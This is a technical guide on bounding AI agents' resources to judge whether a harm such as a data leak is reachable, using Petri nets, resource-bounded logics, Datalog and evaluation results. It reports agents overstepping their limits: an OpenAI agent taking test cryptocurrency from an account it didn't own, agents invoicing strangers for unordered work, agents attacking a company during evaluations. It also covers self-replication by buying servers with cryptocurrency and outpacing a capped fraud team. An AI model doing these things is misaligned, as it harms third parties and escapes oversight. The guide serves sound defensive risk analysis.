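Adding the agents' balances assumes that they can pool their money. If the seller requires a single payment from one account, and neither agent can send money to the other, two agents with 60 dollars each can't buy a 100-dollar item. The analyst can give each agent its own place for money and add a transition for each way of moving it, such as a transfer, a gift card or a purchase on another agent's behalf. Putting all the money in one place is simpler, and it may add false alarms but won't cause the analysis to miss a risk.

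The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that an agent whose goal needs more compute or access than it has is more likely to recruit others, because it is less likely to succeed alone. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations, they seem to have sought out other agents mainly after getting stuck. If an analysis finds that an agent is 40 dollars short of what it needs to cause a harm, the next step is to check who could lend it the money.

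### One account, two plans

Now suppose two agents share one account with 100 dollars, and each plans to spend 60. Either plan works alone, but together they need 120. Adding the agents' budgets would be a mistake here, because it would count the same 100 dollars twice. In the net, both payments take tokens from the same place, so only one can go through.

If the two purchases are a server and a domain name for a phishing site, the shortage prevents the harm. But if the second payment is for the nightly backup, the shortage causes harm by stopping the backup, and an audit of each agent alone would miss this.

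### Three travel planners

*When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (Dev, Basak and colleagues, 2026) measures how often plans that are sound separately exceed a shared budget when combined. The study combined three unmodified travel programs. One plans the itinerary, one chooses flights, lodging and other bookings, and one decides what to pack. Each program stays within its own limits, but paid attractions and bookings draw on the same budget.

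They chose one trip in each of 88 cities and made 31 requests for each trip, 2,728 in all. One request per trip had no budget. The other 30 paired each of three request types with each of ten budgets, from 0.7 to 2 times the trip's *floor*, the smallest budget for which a joint search found an acceptable plan. Since prices are uncertain, a plan counts as within budget if it has at least a 90% chance of staying under it.

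When the programs ran one after another, 51% of their plans broke a shared limit. Many of those requests had no feasible plan. Among the 1,584 budgeted requests that did have one, 20.7% still got a plan that broke a limit. That rate depended heavily on the budget, falling from 67% at the floor to 4.5% at 1.25 times the floor. Weighted by the budgets people chose in an earlier user study, the failure rate was 5.2% of budgeted requests.

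Their solution starts with a check called a slack gate. Before each program runs, the gate simulates the cost of the whole trip in 2,000 scenarios and finds the amount that would cover 90% of them. If the budget covers that amount, the next program makes its own plan, and the gate repeats the calculation with the actual choices in place of the estimates. If the budget is too small, a joint search chooses the itinerary and the bookings together. Packing uses no money, so it can run afterwards. The same gate also checks time and luggage space.

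This system produced an acceptable plan for every request that had one. A separate simulation with 100,000 scenarios per plan rejected none of these plans. The system made 54% as many calls to the programs as one that always planned jointly. In the 737 requests where the gate flagged no risk, no plan broke a limit. In 30.5% of the requests where it flagged a risk, running the programs in sequence would have worked. The gate's mistakes about limits were therefore all false alarms, which led to unnecessary joint planning but no overspending.

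### Why separate margins fail

Dev and colleagues tried giving each program its own share of the budget, reserving 5% to 30% for attractions and leaving the rest for bookings. Depending on the split, 40.4% to 52.9% of budgeted requests still got a plan that exceeded a limit.

A safety margin for each cost doesn't solve the problem either, because prices tend to rise together. Suppose a trip has $k$ purchases, each with an expected price of 1,000 dollars and a standard deviation of 100, and every pair of prices has correlation $\rho$. If prices follow a normal distribution, a 90% chance of staying within budget requires a reserve, on top of the expected total, of

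$$128 \times \sqrt{k + k(k-1)\rho}$$

For ten independent purchases, the reserve is about 405 dollars, because high and low prices mostly cancel. If the prices have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 950 dollars. Adding ten separate margins of 128 dollars gives 1,280 dollars, which is the right reserve only if the prices are perfectly correlated.

The study found both errors. Separate margins never led to overspending, but they left a plan for only 30% of requests, while a margin on the joint total left one for 60%. When the system treated prices as independent, 92% of the plans it released failed the 90% test. No single program could calculate the right margin, because none had access to the others' costs.

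### Fresh samples and wrong models

A second problem comes from choosing the best of many plans on the same 2,000 scenarios. Some plans appear to use little of the budget only because they happen to do well on those scenarios, and the search tends to pick them. With the gate alone, the larger simulation rejected 22% of all the plans and 81% of those that came within 0.5% of the budget.

Dev and colleagues therefore test each plan on 2,000 new scenarios before release. A plan passes if it overspends in at most 8.85% of them, which leaves some room for sampling error below the 10% limit. If a plan fails, the system tries cheaper ones. Of the 352 plans that the larger simulation had rejected, 351 had a replacement that passed.

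Language models had the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon received the three programs as tools, along with the 90% rule, and answered 260 requests. They went over the money limit in 15% to 30% of cases, mostly by a small margin, with a median overspending risk of 10.3%. A verifier hardly helped, because it used the same scenarios as the models' own cost tool. A test on fresh scenarios removed the money failures but left valid plans for only 32% to 41% of the requests where a valid plan existed. That figure might have been higher if the models had been able to revise the plans that failed the test.

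Fresh scenarios can't correct a wrong cost model, because they come from that model. When costs spread 25% wider than the model assumed, only 0.7% of the released plans still met the 90% rule. Planning jointly for every request did no better. Nearly all the plans failed because the search had pushed them close to the limit. A plan that fails the rule can still be likely to stay within budget. If total costs follow a normal distribution, a plan with a 9% risk of overspending has a 14% risk under the wider spread. Nobody booked any of these trips, so the study can't show how far real prices differ from the model.

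### From overspending to harm

None of these percentages measures how often agents cause harm. The study counts overspending as the failure, but agents can buy a 100-dollar password list without exceeding their budget. The travel programs also report their costs honestly to a central system, which agents that want to cause harm might not do.

The order of work does carry over. An analyst can first add up everything the agents could spend and compare the total with the minimum needed to cause the harm. If the total is large enough, the analyst should then model the separate accounts and the transfers between them. Otherwise, that model is unnecessary.

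An analyst who wants to rule out a harm has to worry that prices will be low, whereas a traveller needs a reserve in case they are high. Suppose a harm requires the ten purchases above, with an expected total of 10,000 dollars, and the agents have 9,200 dollars between them. If the prices are independent, there is about a 0.6% chance that the agents can afford everything. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 14%, because a sale can lower many prices at once.

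A 90% rule may also be too weak, because agents, unlike a traveller who books a trip once, can wait for a day when the harm is within budget. If each day has an independent 10% chance of meeting that condition, the chance of at least one such day in 30 is 96%.

### Agents that may oppose one another

The travel programs all work toward the same trip. A Petri net search makes a similar assumption, because it looks for any run that leads to the harm, including runs in which a monitoring agent does nothing to stop it. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) can instead express whether a group of agents can *force* an outcome, whatever the other agents do. Resource-bounded versions add a budget. For two agents $a$ and $b$ with 60 dollars each, the analyst can check this formula:

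$$\langle\!\langle \{a,b\}^{120} \rangle\!\rangle\; \top\; \mathcal{U}\; \text{leak}$$

The double brackets mean that the group inside has a strategy, which is a choice of actions that may depend on everything that has happened so far. The superscript is the group's combined budget. The symbol $\mathcal{U}$ means "until" and $\top$ is always true, so the last part only requires that a leak happens eventually. The whole formula is true if $a$ and $b$ can guarantee a leak without their net spending ever exceeding 120 dollars. They can spend money they have already earned, but not money they expect to earn later.

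*Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which cooperation reduces the budget a group needs. The example has two abstract resources, which could be money and vouchers. The first agent can sell a voucher for 2 units of money, the second can buy one for 1 unit, and the first can then reach the goal by paying 5 units. Alone, the first agent needs one voucher and 3 units of money. Together, the agents need only the voucher. They sell it and buy it back three times, gaining 1 unit each time, then sell it once more and have the 5 units. Adding up the agents' starting resources would not show that one voucher is enough.

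In this logic, only the group in the brackets has a budget. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues point out in *On the Complexity of Resource-Bounded Logics* that the opponents' actions use no resources and are always available. This can hide a harm. For example, the bank's fraud team can check only 40 payments a day. If the team is the opponent, it has unlimited checks in the model, so the agents can't force an unchecked payment through there, although in reality they can by submitting 41 payments in a day.

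The analyst can avoid this error by putting the fraud team in the brackets with its 40 checks and asking whether it can prevent unchecked releases forever, whatever the agents do. The agents now have unlimited resources, so ignoring their budgets can only add false alarms. This version also detects harms that the agents can't force but that could happen by luck.

### Consuming and producing resources

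The difficulty depends mainly on whether actions can produce resources as well as use them up. Two further grades of difficulty are **EXPTIME**, for problems that take at most exponential time, and **2EXPTIME**, for those that take at most doubly exponential time.

| Resources in the model | Deciding whether the group can force the outcome |
|---|---|
| actions only use resources up | polynomial in the size of the model, exponential in the number of resource types |
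| actions also produce resources, up to a fixed total | EXPTIME-complete |
| unlimited production, only the group has a budget | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| the same, with a single agent | EXPSPACE-complete |
| the same, with several agents but one resource type | in PSPACE |
| unlimited production, opponents have budgets too | undecidable in general |

Alechina and Logan survey most of these results in *State of the Art in Logics for Verification of Resource-Bounded Multi-Agent Systems*. For actions that only consume resources, *Model checking coalitional games in shortage resource scenarios* (2013) gives the running time of an early algorithm as about $|\varphi|^{2r+1} \times |G|$, where $|\varphi|$ is the length of the formula, $r$ is the number of resource types and $|G|$ is the size of the model. Each extra resource type therefore multiplies the time by the square of the formula's length.

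Letting actions produce resources makes the problem harder because agents can gain resources by repeating a loop, as they do with the voucher. When the 2015 algorithm finds a loop that increases one resource and reduces no others, it treats that resource as unlimited from then on. A single agent has no opponents, and the problem is then as hard as coverability in a Petri net. Adding opponents raises the complexity from EXPSPACE to 2EXPTIME.

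Bulling and Farwer show in *On the (Un-)Decidability of Model Checking Resource-Bounded Agents* why giving opponents budgets can make the problem undecidable. Two resources can represent the counters of a two-counter machine. The agents can't directly test whether a resource has run out, but an opponent can do it for them. Whenever the first agent acts as though a counter is zero, the opponent may take an action that uses one unit of that resource and leads to an error. This action is possible only if the counter isn't zero, so the first agent can be sure of success only by simulating the machine correctly.

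Bulling and Farwer also prove that the problem can be undecidable even with a single agent, if the formula is about what the agent could do later with its remaining resources. Alechina, Bulling and Logan identify two restrictions behind an earlier proof of decidability: only the group has a budget, and agents get fresh resources whenever they reconsider their strategy. According to the survey, a limited form of the problem with remaining resources is decidable if every agent can always do nothing without using resources.

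### Competing for the same account

*Model Checking Resource Bounded Systems with Shared Resources* (Bulling and Nguyen, 2015) studies opponents that draw on the same pool as the group. In its example, a university department has 4,000 dollars for travel to a conference. A lecturer can request 500 dollars, a professor up to 1,000 and the dean up to 2,000. Three lecturers need 1,500 between them, but if the dean and two professors take 1,000 each, only 1,000 remains, so the lecturers can't be sure that all three will go. If the professors cooperate by holding back, the lecturers can be sure, because the dean can take at most 2,000.

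In this model, the opponents have first claim on the money, which is a sensible assumption for safeguards. If three monitoring agents share an account with the agents they watch, the analyst should check whether the monitors can still do their work after the watched agents have spent all they can.

Bulling and Nguyen prove that such questions are decidable with one shared resource that can grow without limit, and undecidable with two or more. Resources with a fixed maximum keep the questions decidable, because the analyst can encode each possible amount in the model's states, although this can make the model very large. Questions about two agents with prepaid accounts and no income are therefore always decidable, even if the model gives their opponents budgets too.

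A time limit can also make the problem easier. If every action consumes a resource that nobody can replenish, such as time, every run eventually ends. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) shows that the 2EXPTIME-complete problem then needs only polynomial memory, provided that budgets are written in unary, so that a budget of 100 takes 100 symbols.

An analyst can ask what budget the group would need instead of testing one budget at a time. That minimum is the threshold that belongs in a risk report. Alechina, Demri and Logan's *Parameterised Resource-Bounded ATL* gives an algorithm for computing it and proves that the problem is still 2EXPTIME-complete.

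Another way to reduce the work is to consider only simple strategies. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)*, study agents whose budget can't be refilled and whose strategies have limited complexity. If both limits are fixed, checking a formula takes polynomial time. They tested their method on a drone rescue with an adversary. But if an analyst limits the attackers' strategies, the method can miss a harm that requires a more complicated strategy. Limiting the defenders' strategies is safer, because a simple defence that works against every attack rules out the harm.

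## Where the numbers come from

To compute a set closure, an analyst only has to know whether the agent has each resource. For a counting model, the analyst also has to know how much the agent has, how much each step uses and how much more the agent could get. For a harm of presence, such as the leak, a verdict of "unreachable" is safe only if the model doesn't understate any budget or overstate what any step uses. The analyst therefore needs an upper bound on each budget and a lower bound on what each step uses. A best guess isn't enough, because a median estimate of the agent's money is too low half the time.

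### The threshold budget

The *threshold budget* for a harm is the smallest amount of a resource that lets the agent reach it, given everything else the agent starts with. For the office agent's leak, the threshold is 12 units of money, and the agent has 10. If both prices are actually 5 units instead of 6, an error of one sixth, then 10 units are enough. One hour of paid work at 2 units would also bring the agent to 12. Smaller errors can combine. If both prices are 5.5 units and the agent gets a sign-up credit of 1 unit, it needs 11 units and has 11.

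A backward search from the harm gives the threshold directly. An analyst whose tool returns only yes or no can find it by repeatedly halving the range, because extra money never takes away an option. Ten runs are enough if the threshold is a whole number from 1 to 1,024. Halving fails for harms of absence, such as the one with the monitoring service, because extra money can make them unreachable.

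When two resources can replace each other, the threshold is a list of combinations. If each hour of work pays 2 units of money, the leak needs 12 units and no hours, or 10 units and one hour, and so on down to no money and six hours. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that comparing what agents and humans spend requires a common unit such as dollars. In a risk model, though, converting resources into one unit is right only if the agent can actually exchange them. For example, an agent that can't sell its spare compute hours can't use them to pay for a server.

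### Setting the bounds

The analyst can then work through four steps:

1. For each resource, list every way the agent could get more of it.
2. Set a highest plausible amount for each source and a lowest plausible price for each purchase.
3. Compute the threshold at the lowest prices.
4. Compare it with the highest plausible budget.

The first step is the easiest to get wrong. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) offers a starting point, a balance equation for simulated agents that have to earn the credit they run on. The equation takes an agent's balance, subtracts the cost of its model calls and a daily charge, and adds its pay for accepted tasks and any net transfers from other agents. For an upper bound, the analyst drops every cost the agent might avoid. Real agents may also have refunds, credit lines, free trials and gifts.

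Agents may also take resources that don't belong to them. In October 2026, an OpenAI research agent took test Ethereum, a practice version of the cryptocurrency, to finish a coding task (Dent, 2026, *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*). *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the agent took the funds to cover transaction fees. Few analysts would have listed other people's accounts as a source of funds for a coding agent.

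The relevant price is the lowest the agent could find anywhere, including discounts. A free tier makes the price zero, so the analyst needs either a limit on what the agent may hold, such as the one Zhu and Wang propose, or to treat the item as always available.

Suppose the analyst of the office agent arrives at these ranges:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | 10 | 10 |
| One hour of paid work | 0 | 2 |
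| Sign-up credit | 0 | 1 |
| **Total money** | **10** | **13** |
| Price of the server | 5 | 6 |
| Price of the account | 6 | 7 |
| **Threshold for the leak** | **11** | **13** |

The highest budget, 13, is above the lowest threshold, 11, so the analyst can't call the leak unreachable. The analyst can't be certain it is reachable either, because the lowest budget, 10, is below the highest threshold, 13. The operator can rule out the leak by blocking paid work and sign-up credits, which lowers the highest budget to 10 and makes the leak unreachable at any price in the range. This is probably easier than finding out exactly what the server costs.

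### What agents have earned

A balance is easy to bound because a bank enforces the limit. Earnings are harder to bound. The newest evidence on them comes from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models start real businesses. Faisal (2026) describes the set-up in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses for 77 hours, starting on 30 November 2026. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. All 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, excluding the cost of the models' compute.

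A risk model shouldn't record those losses as "no income". A loss is calculated after advertising and other spending, while an upper bound has to cover all income. One business, which sold same-day funeral programmes, lost 503 dollars but took in 338, and it had up to 1,338 dollars to spend over the whole run. Fifteen losses also don't prove that the chance of a profit is zero. If the businesses were independent and each had an 18% chance of profit, all 15 would still lose money about one time in 20.

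The benchmark's rules ban cold outreach and require easy refunds, so they exclude some of the income a misbehaving agent might pursue. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a looser test from the summer. Seven agents each got $300 and an unlocked computer, and were told to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Their revenue was zero, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. But two agents sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work nobody had ordered, and the company stopped those runs and voided the invoices. The largest invoice was for $599. If one recipient had paid it, that agent would have had about three times its starting money, so the zero revenue is partly a result of the company's intervention.

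The same test shows how easily an analyst can overlook a resource. The agents spent about 360 dollars from their accounts, but the company paid around 2,800 dollars for their model calls. That is about 400 dollars per agent, more than an agent's entire balance. When the operator pays for these calls, the agent receives a subsidy that doesn't appear in its account. In an earlier run, reported in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the balance of a single agent with an existing phone app fell from 350 dollars to 250.50 in 24 hours, again with no new revenue.

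Simulations give much higher figures. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs, or roughly $43 a day. Simulated customers may be easier to please than real ones, but the real businesses had only about three days, and many new businesses lose money that early whoever runs them. For an agent that will run for months, the simulated figure is the more cautious upper bound.

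### What agents can acquire

An agent with money still has to use it to get servers and accounts. If it can't pass an identity check or complete an order, the purchase rule doesn't apply, whatever the price.

This barrier has been getting lower, and compute doesn't have to come from a data centre. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, conclude that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that one of their tests ran a model at 0.39 tokens a second on 15 television boxes costing about 55 dollars each, or 825 dollars in all. The rental price of a powerful server is therefore not a safe lower bound on the price of compute, though at that speed time may become the scarce resource.

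Buying servers doesn't require a clever agent either. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents a program that pays real Bitcoin for commercial servers and sets up copies of itself on them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers how a language-model agent might do the same with its own earnings. The agent can make a copy once its savings exceed a "replication budget", which is the same thing as a threshold budget. The paper also points out that whoever has the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money without verifying their identity, and that some sellers of compute accept cryptocurrency. An analyst who lists "bank account" as a necessary input for renting a server may therefore have left out a rule for renting one with cryptocurrency.

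The longest series of measurements comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its RepliBench tests, introduced in 2025, cover the steps an AI system would need to copy itself, including passing a financial service's identity checks and buying compute from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results on 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. The models did best at obtaining compute and money and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The tests are simplified, and AISI thought the models unlikely to succeed under real conditions, but the upward trend matters more for a bound. An analyst in late 2026 has no good reason to assume that an agent with enough money will fail to buy compute.

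### Tokens are a budget too

Many entries on an analyst's list are skills, such as breaking into a company network. The evidence for them usually comes from tests, and every test has a limit on time or tokens. If an agent fails, we know only that it couldn't do the task within that limit.

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An analyst who tested an agent with 2.5 million tokens and left the skill off the list would have missed every harm that depends on it, whether they used set closure or counting. It would be better to write a rule that consumes 30 million tokens and produces access to the network. A failed test then gives a lower bound on the number of tokens a skill needs. Even this bound is uncertain, because an agent that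 succeeds 45% of the time will still fail five attempts in a row about one time in 20.

The newest studies disagree on how far extra tokens or time can take a model. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) raises the time limits on a set of command-line tasks by up to 32 times. With the original limits, GPT 5.4's accuracy varied by about 20 percentage points depending on the harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. Most of that difference disappeared with more time, so the weaker combinations were mainly slower. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some models now keep improving beyond the most compute they ever used on one task in training, which makes it much harder to test for dangerous capabilities. But *Budget Internalization* (2026) shows that training under a fixed token limit can make a model less able to benefit from a larger one. An analyst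 therefore can't apply a curve measured on one model to another.

AISI's own results, from July 2026, give the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. Around 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite needed at least 10 million tokens.

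The gain depends heavily on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts at each task under each condition. These are the average gains on five of the benchmarks when they went beyond the usual limits:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
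| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because the comparison starts from the usual token limits, which are already high there. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, extra tokens brought almost no gain. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Many steps in a cyberattack can be checked, because the agent can see whether it got in.

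Extra spending may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, with results on BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks from logs. Success on Cybench rose with the dollars spent per task, while more expensive runs on BOTS v1 didn't reliably do better. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are a reason not to assume that doubling a monitor's budget offsets doubling an agent's.

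Thresholds err on the side of caution in one way, because they assume that the agent spends every unit perfectly, and real agents don't. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026) deducts credits for each token, local test and second that agents use in programming contests, and finds that they manage their budgets poorly, alone and in teams. An agent like this would usually need more than the threshold, so the assumption can only add false alarms.

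Measuring how many tokens a skill takes itself uses many tokens. Some evaluations now take hundreds of millions, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), which introduces a tool that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. An analyst can save more tokens by first finding out which skills the verdict depends on. If the agent still couldn't cause the harm when a skill took no tokens, the number it actually takes doesn't affect the verdict.

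### How long a verdict lasts

A lower bound on a price is only good until the price falls. If the threshold is $T$, the highest plausible budget is $B$ and prices halve every $h$ months, the agent can afford the harm after

$$t = h \log_2 \frac{T}{B}$$

months. Suppose prices halve every year. The office agent's margin of 12 to 10 lasts a little over three months, while a harm that costs ten times the budget stays out of reach for about 40 months. The formula assumes that all the prices fall together. If only compute gets cheaper, the analyst should apply the fall to that part of the cost alone.

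Tokens are the clearest case, since AISI expects capabilities that were once too expensive to use to become affordable as the price per token falls. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same task, as McFadyen and colleagues found on four of the six benchmarks where they measured this. The two effects multiply, so if the price per token and the number of tokens both halve, the task costs a quarter as much.

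Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. For cyber tasks, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models can complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. At that rate, a task four times too long for today's agents would become feasible in a little over nine months. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper. AISI also found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. A verdict that relies on a provider's fees or account limits may therefore hold for only a few months.

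Progress can also be too sudden for any formula to predict. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. An analyst who had tested GPT-5.6 Sol and then waited for a yearly review could have badly underestimated what agents can do for months.

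The analyst should therefore rerun the model whenever the agent gets a new underlying model, a new tool or a new source of income, and otherwise well before the date the formula gives. For the office agent, a monthly rerun would be reasonable. Rerunning takes little work if the threshold is already in the report, because the analyst only has to check whether any price or budget has crossed it.

### When the figures are unreliable

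Set closure can look like the safer choice because it has no resource figures that could be wrong. Suppose a verdict of "unreachable" depends on ten independent bounds, each with a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is only 35%. Some of the wrong ones may not matter, but the analyst often can't tell which. Such figures can also be fragile. Dev and colleagues found that slightly wider cost variation made nearly all their plans fail the 90% rule.

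If an analyst has no good bound on a resource, the model can treat it as unlimited, as set closure treats every resource. Counting then rules out a harm only by using bounds that the team is prepared to defend. It can also rule out a harm despite large errors in the figures if the margin is large. If a harm requires 1,000 units and the agent has 10, the true requirement could be nine times lower and the true supply nine times higher, and the agent still wouldn't have enough. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, makes a related case for evaluating models with curves of performance against compute instead of single scores. An analyst can read from a curve how much compute a skill requires, and so how large the margin is.

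How much of the benefit remains depends on how far the thresholds lie above the budget. In the marketplace where services cost 6 units each and every pair enables a harm, an agent with 10 units is below the threshold of 12. A team that wants a twofold margin at that budget has to flag all 4,950 harms, just as set closure does. Cutting the budget below 6 units would provide the margin, but then the agent couldn't buy a single service. If a harm instead needs 20 services, it costs 120 units, so a cap of 50 rules it out with more than a twofold margin and still lets the agent buy eight services.

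## Choosing tools and running the analysis

With bounds on the resources in hand, the analyst can run the whole analysis. Quick methods settle most harms, so the order of work matters more than the choice of tool:

1. Compute the set closure, treating every resource as reusable.
2. For each harm outside the closure, check whether any step toward it depends on something being absent. If none does, the harm is unreachable and needs no figures.
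3. For each harm inside the closure, take the recorded derivation, mark the consumables and replay the steps, subtracting what each one uses. If the agent can afford every step, the harm is reachable.
4. Where the replay fails, try the polynomial tests, such as the state equation.
5. Run an exact tool on what remains, with a time limit.
6. Record each verdict with its certificate and its assumptions.

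If a harm depends on something being absent, the analyst skips steps 3 and 4, except for the trap check, and uses a tool that can test whether a count is zero.

### Four harms of the office agent

The office agent has 10 units of money, one approval and a reusable login. Suppose the analyst worries about four harms. The agent might delete payroll records, which requires a payroll login that no rule provides. It might get a copy of the customer records, or leak them publicly. It might also open a credit line in the company's name, which the bank gives free to any customer with a balance of 12 units.

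For the closure, the analyst can use Soufflé, a Datalog engine that Oracle Labs made open source in 2016. The whole input is short:

```
.decl has(item: symbol)
.output has
has("money"). has("approval"). has("login").
has("server")  :- has("money").
has("account") :- has("money").
has("data")    :- has("approval"), has("login").
has("leak")    :- has("server"), has("account"), has("data").
has("credit line")     :- has("money").
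has("payroll deleted") :- has("payroll login").
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The output contains everything except the payroll login and the deleted payroll, so the first harm is settled. The other three go on to the later steps:

| Harm | Closure | Replay | State equation | Exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| payroll deleted | unreachable | | | |
| copy of customer records | possible | reachable | | |
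| public leak | possible | fails at the second purchase | unreachable | |
| credit line | possible | fails, 2 units short | inconclusive | unreachable |

The state equation can't rule out the credit line because the bank only looks at the 12 units, so they cancel. For the last step, the analyst writes the model as a Petri net. Tina, a toolbox of Petri net programs, has a text format with one place or transition on each line:

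```
pl money (10)
pl approval (1)
pl login (1)
tr rent money*6 -> server
tr open money*6 -> account
tr export approval login -> login data
tr publish server account data -> data leak
tr borrow money*12 -> money*12 credit
```

A net this small doesn't need a Petri net checker. Soufflé can do arithmetic, so the analyst can make each fact describe a whole marking:

```
.decl state(m:number, a:number, s:number, k:number, d:number, l:number)
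.output state
state(10, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0).
state(m-6, a, s+1, k, d, l) :- state(m, a, s, k, d, l), m >= 6.
state(m-6, a, s, k+1, d, l) :- state(m, a, s, k, d, l), m >= 6.
state(m, a-1, s, k, d+1, l) :- state(m, a, s, k, d, l), a >= 1.
state(m, a, s-1, k-1, d, l+1) :- state(m, a, s, k, d, l),
                                 s >= 1, k >= 1, d >= 1.
```

The six numbers are the amounts of money, approvals, servers, accounts, copies of the data and leaks. The login never changes, so it can be left out. Soufflé finds the same six markings as the hand search. None has a leak, and none has 12 units of money, so the bank never opens the credit line. This method works only when the number of markings is finite. In the variant where the agent collects keys by returning servers, the program would keep adding rows without end.

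If the agent can also do an hour of paid work, the replay still fails, but the state equation now has a solution. Only the last step, the exact search, can then determine whether the leak is possible.

### What to record

The final run should use the lowest plausible prices, 5 units for the server and 6 for the account. At those prices the agent can rent two servers, so the list grows from six markings to eight, still without a leak. The record for the leak could then read:

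- **Verdict:** unreachable.
- **Certificate:** $\text{money} + 5\,\text{server} + 6\,\text{account} + 11\,\text{leak} = 10$ at every marking.
- **Threshold:** 11 units of money.
- **Assumptions:** The agent has at most 10 units and can't earn, borrow or get refunds. The server costs at least 5 units and the account at least 6. The payment system checks and subtracts in one step.
- **Next run:** in a month, or when the agent gets a new model, tool or source of money.

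A reviewer can check this certificate by hand, and a program can check longer ones. *SMPT* (Amat and Dal Zilio, 2023) presents a Petri net checker that can export a separator as its certificate. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, can check the separator's three properties.

The solver could have a bug too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) extends the solver z3 to write a certificate whenever it finds that constraints have no solution, and a verified program checks the certificate. Steps that z3 can't yet justify appear in the certificate as holes, which always fail the check. So far the checker accepts only the kind of input produced by Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, so it may not accept queries from a Petri net tool.

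If the exact tool runs out of time, the verdict is "undecided". For safety purposes the team should treat such a harm as reachable.

### Tool families

| Family | Examples | Input | Can it show that a harm is unreachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog engines | Soufflé, FlowLog | if-then rules | yes, by closure, or by listing markings if there are finitely many |
| Petri net checkers | Tapaal, ITS-Tools, SMPT | PNML, a shared XML format | yes, often even with infinitely many markings |
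| Provers for unbounded nets | KReach, FastForward | Petri nets | KReach in principle, FastForward sometimes |
| Numeric planners | Metric-FF, ENHSP | PDDL, the standard planning language | mainly when the search space is finite |
| Rewriting languages | Maude | rules on multisets | when the number of states is finite |
| Linear-logic languages | Celf, Ceptre | linear-logic rules | no, they are built to produce runs |

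Datalog engines are faster than an agent model requires. *Compiling Linear Datalog to SQL for Program Analysis* (2026) calls Soufflé the dominant engine of its kind, but newer ones have overtaken it on many tasks. In *FlowLog* (2026), the engine of that name beat Soufflé on all 24 program-analysis benchmarks. Its median speed-up was 3.9 times on one suite, where it used about twice as much memory, and 5.9 times on the other. An earlier paper on the same engine, *FlowLog* (2025), includes a case where Soufflé was faster, taking 67.8 seconds to FlowLog's 112. All of these inputs are far larger than a list of an agent's capabilities. For a model with 5,000 rules, an analyst should choose the engine that colleagues can read and install. FlowLog's ability to update its results after a change is more useful than its extra speed, because Soufflé has to start again.

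Logic programming systems can also search nets with at most one token in each place. *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System* (2026) reports a benchmark in which each state is a list of the places that have a token. Time and memory grew almost in proportion to the number of states up to 8 million, after which memory ran short.

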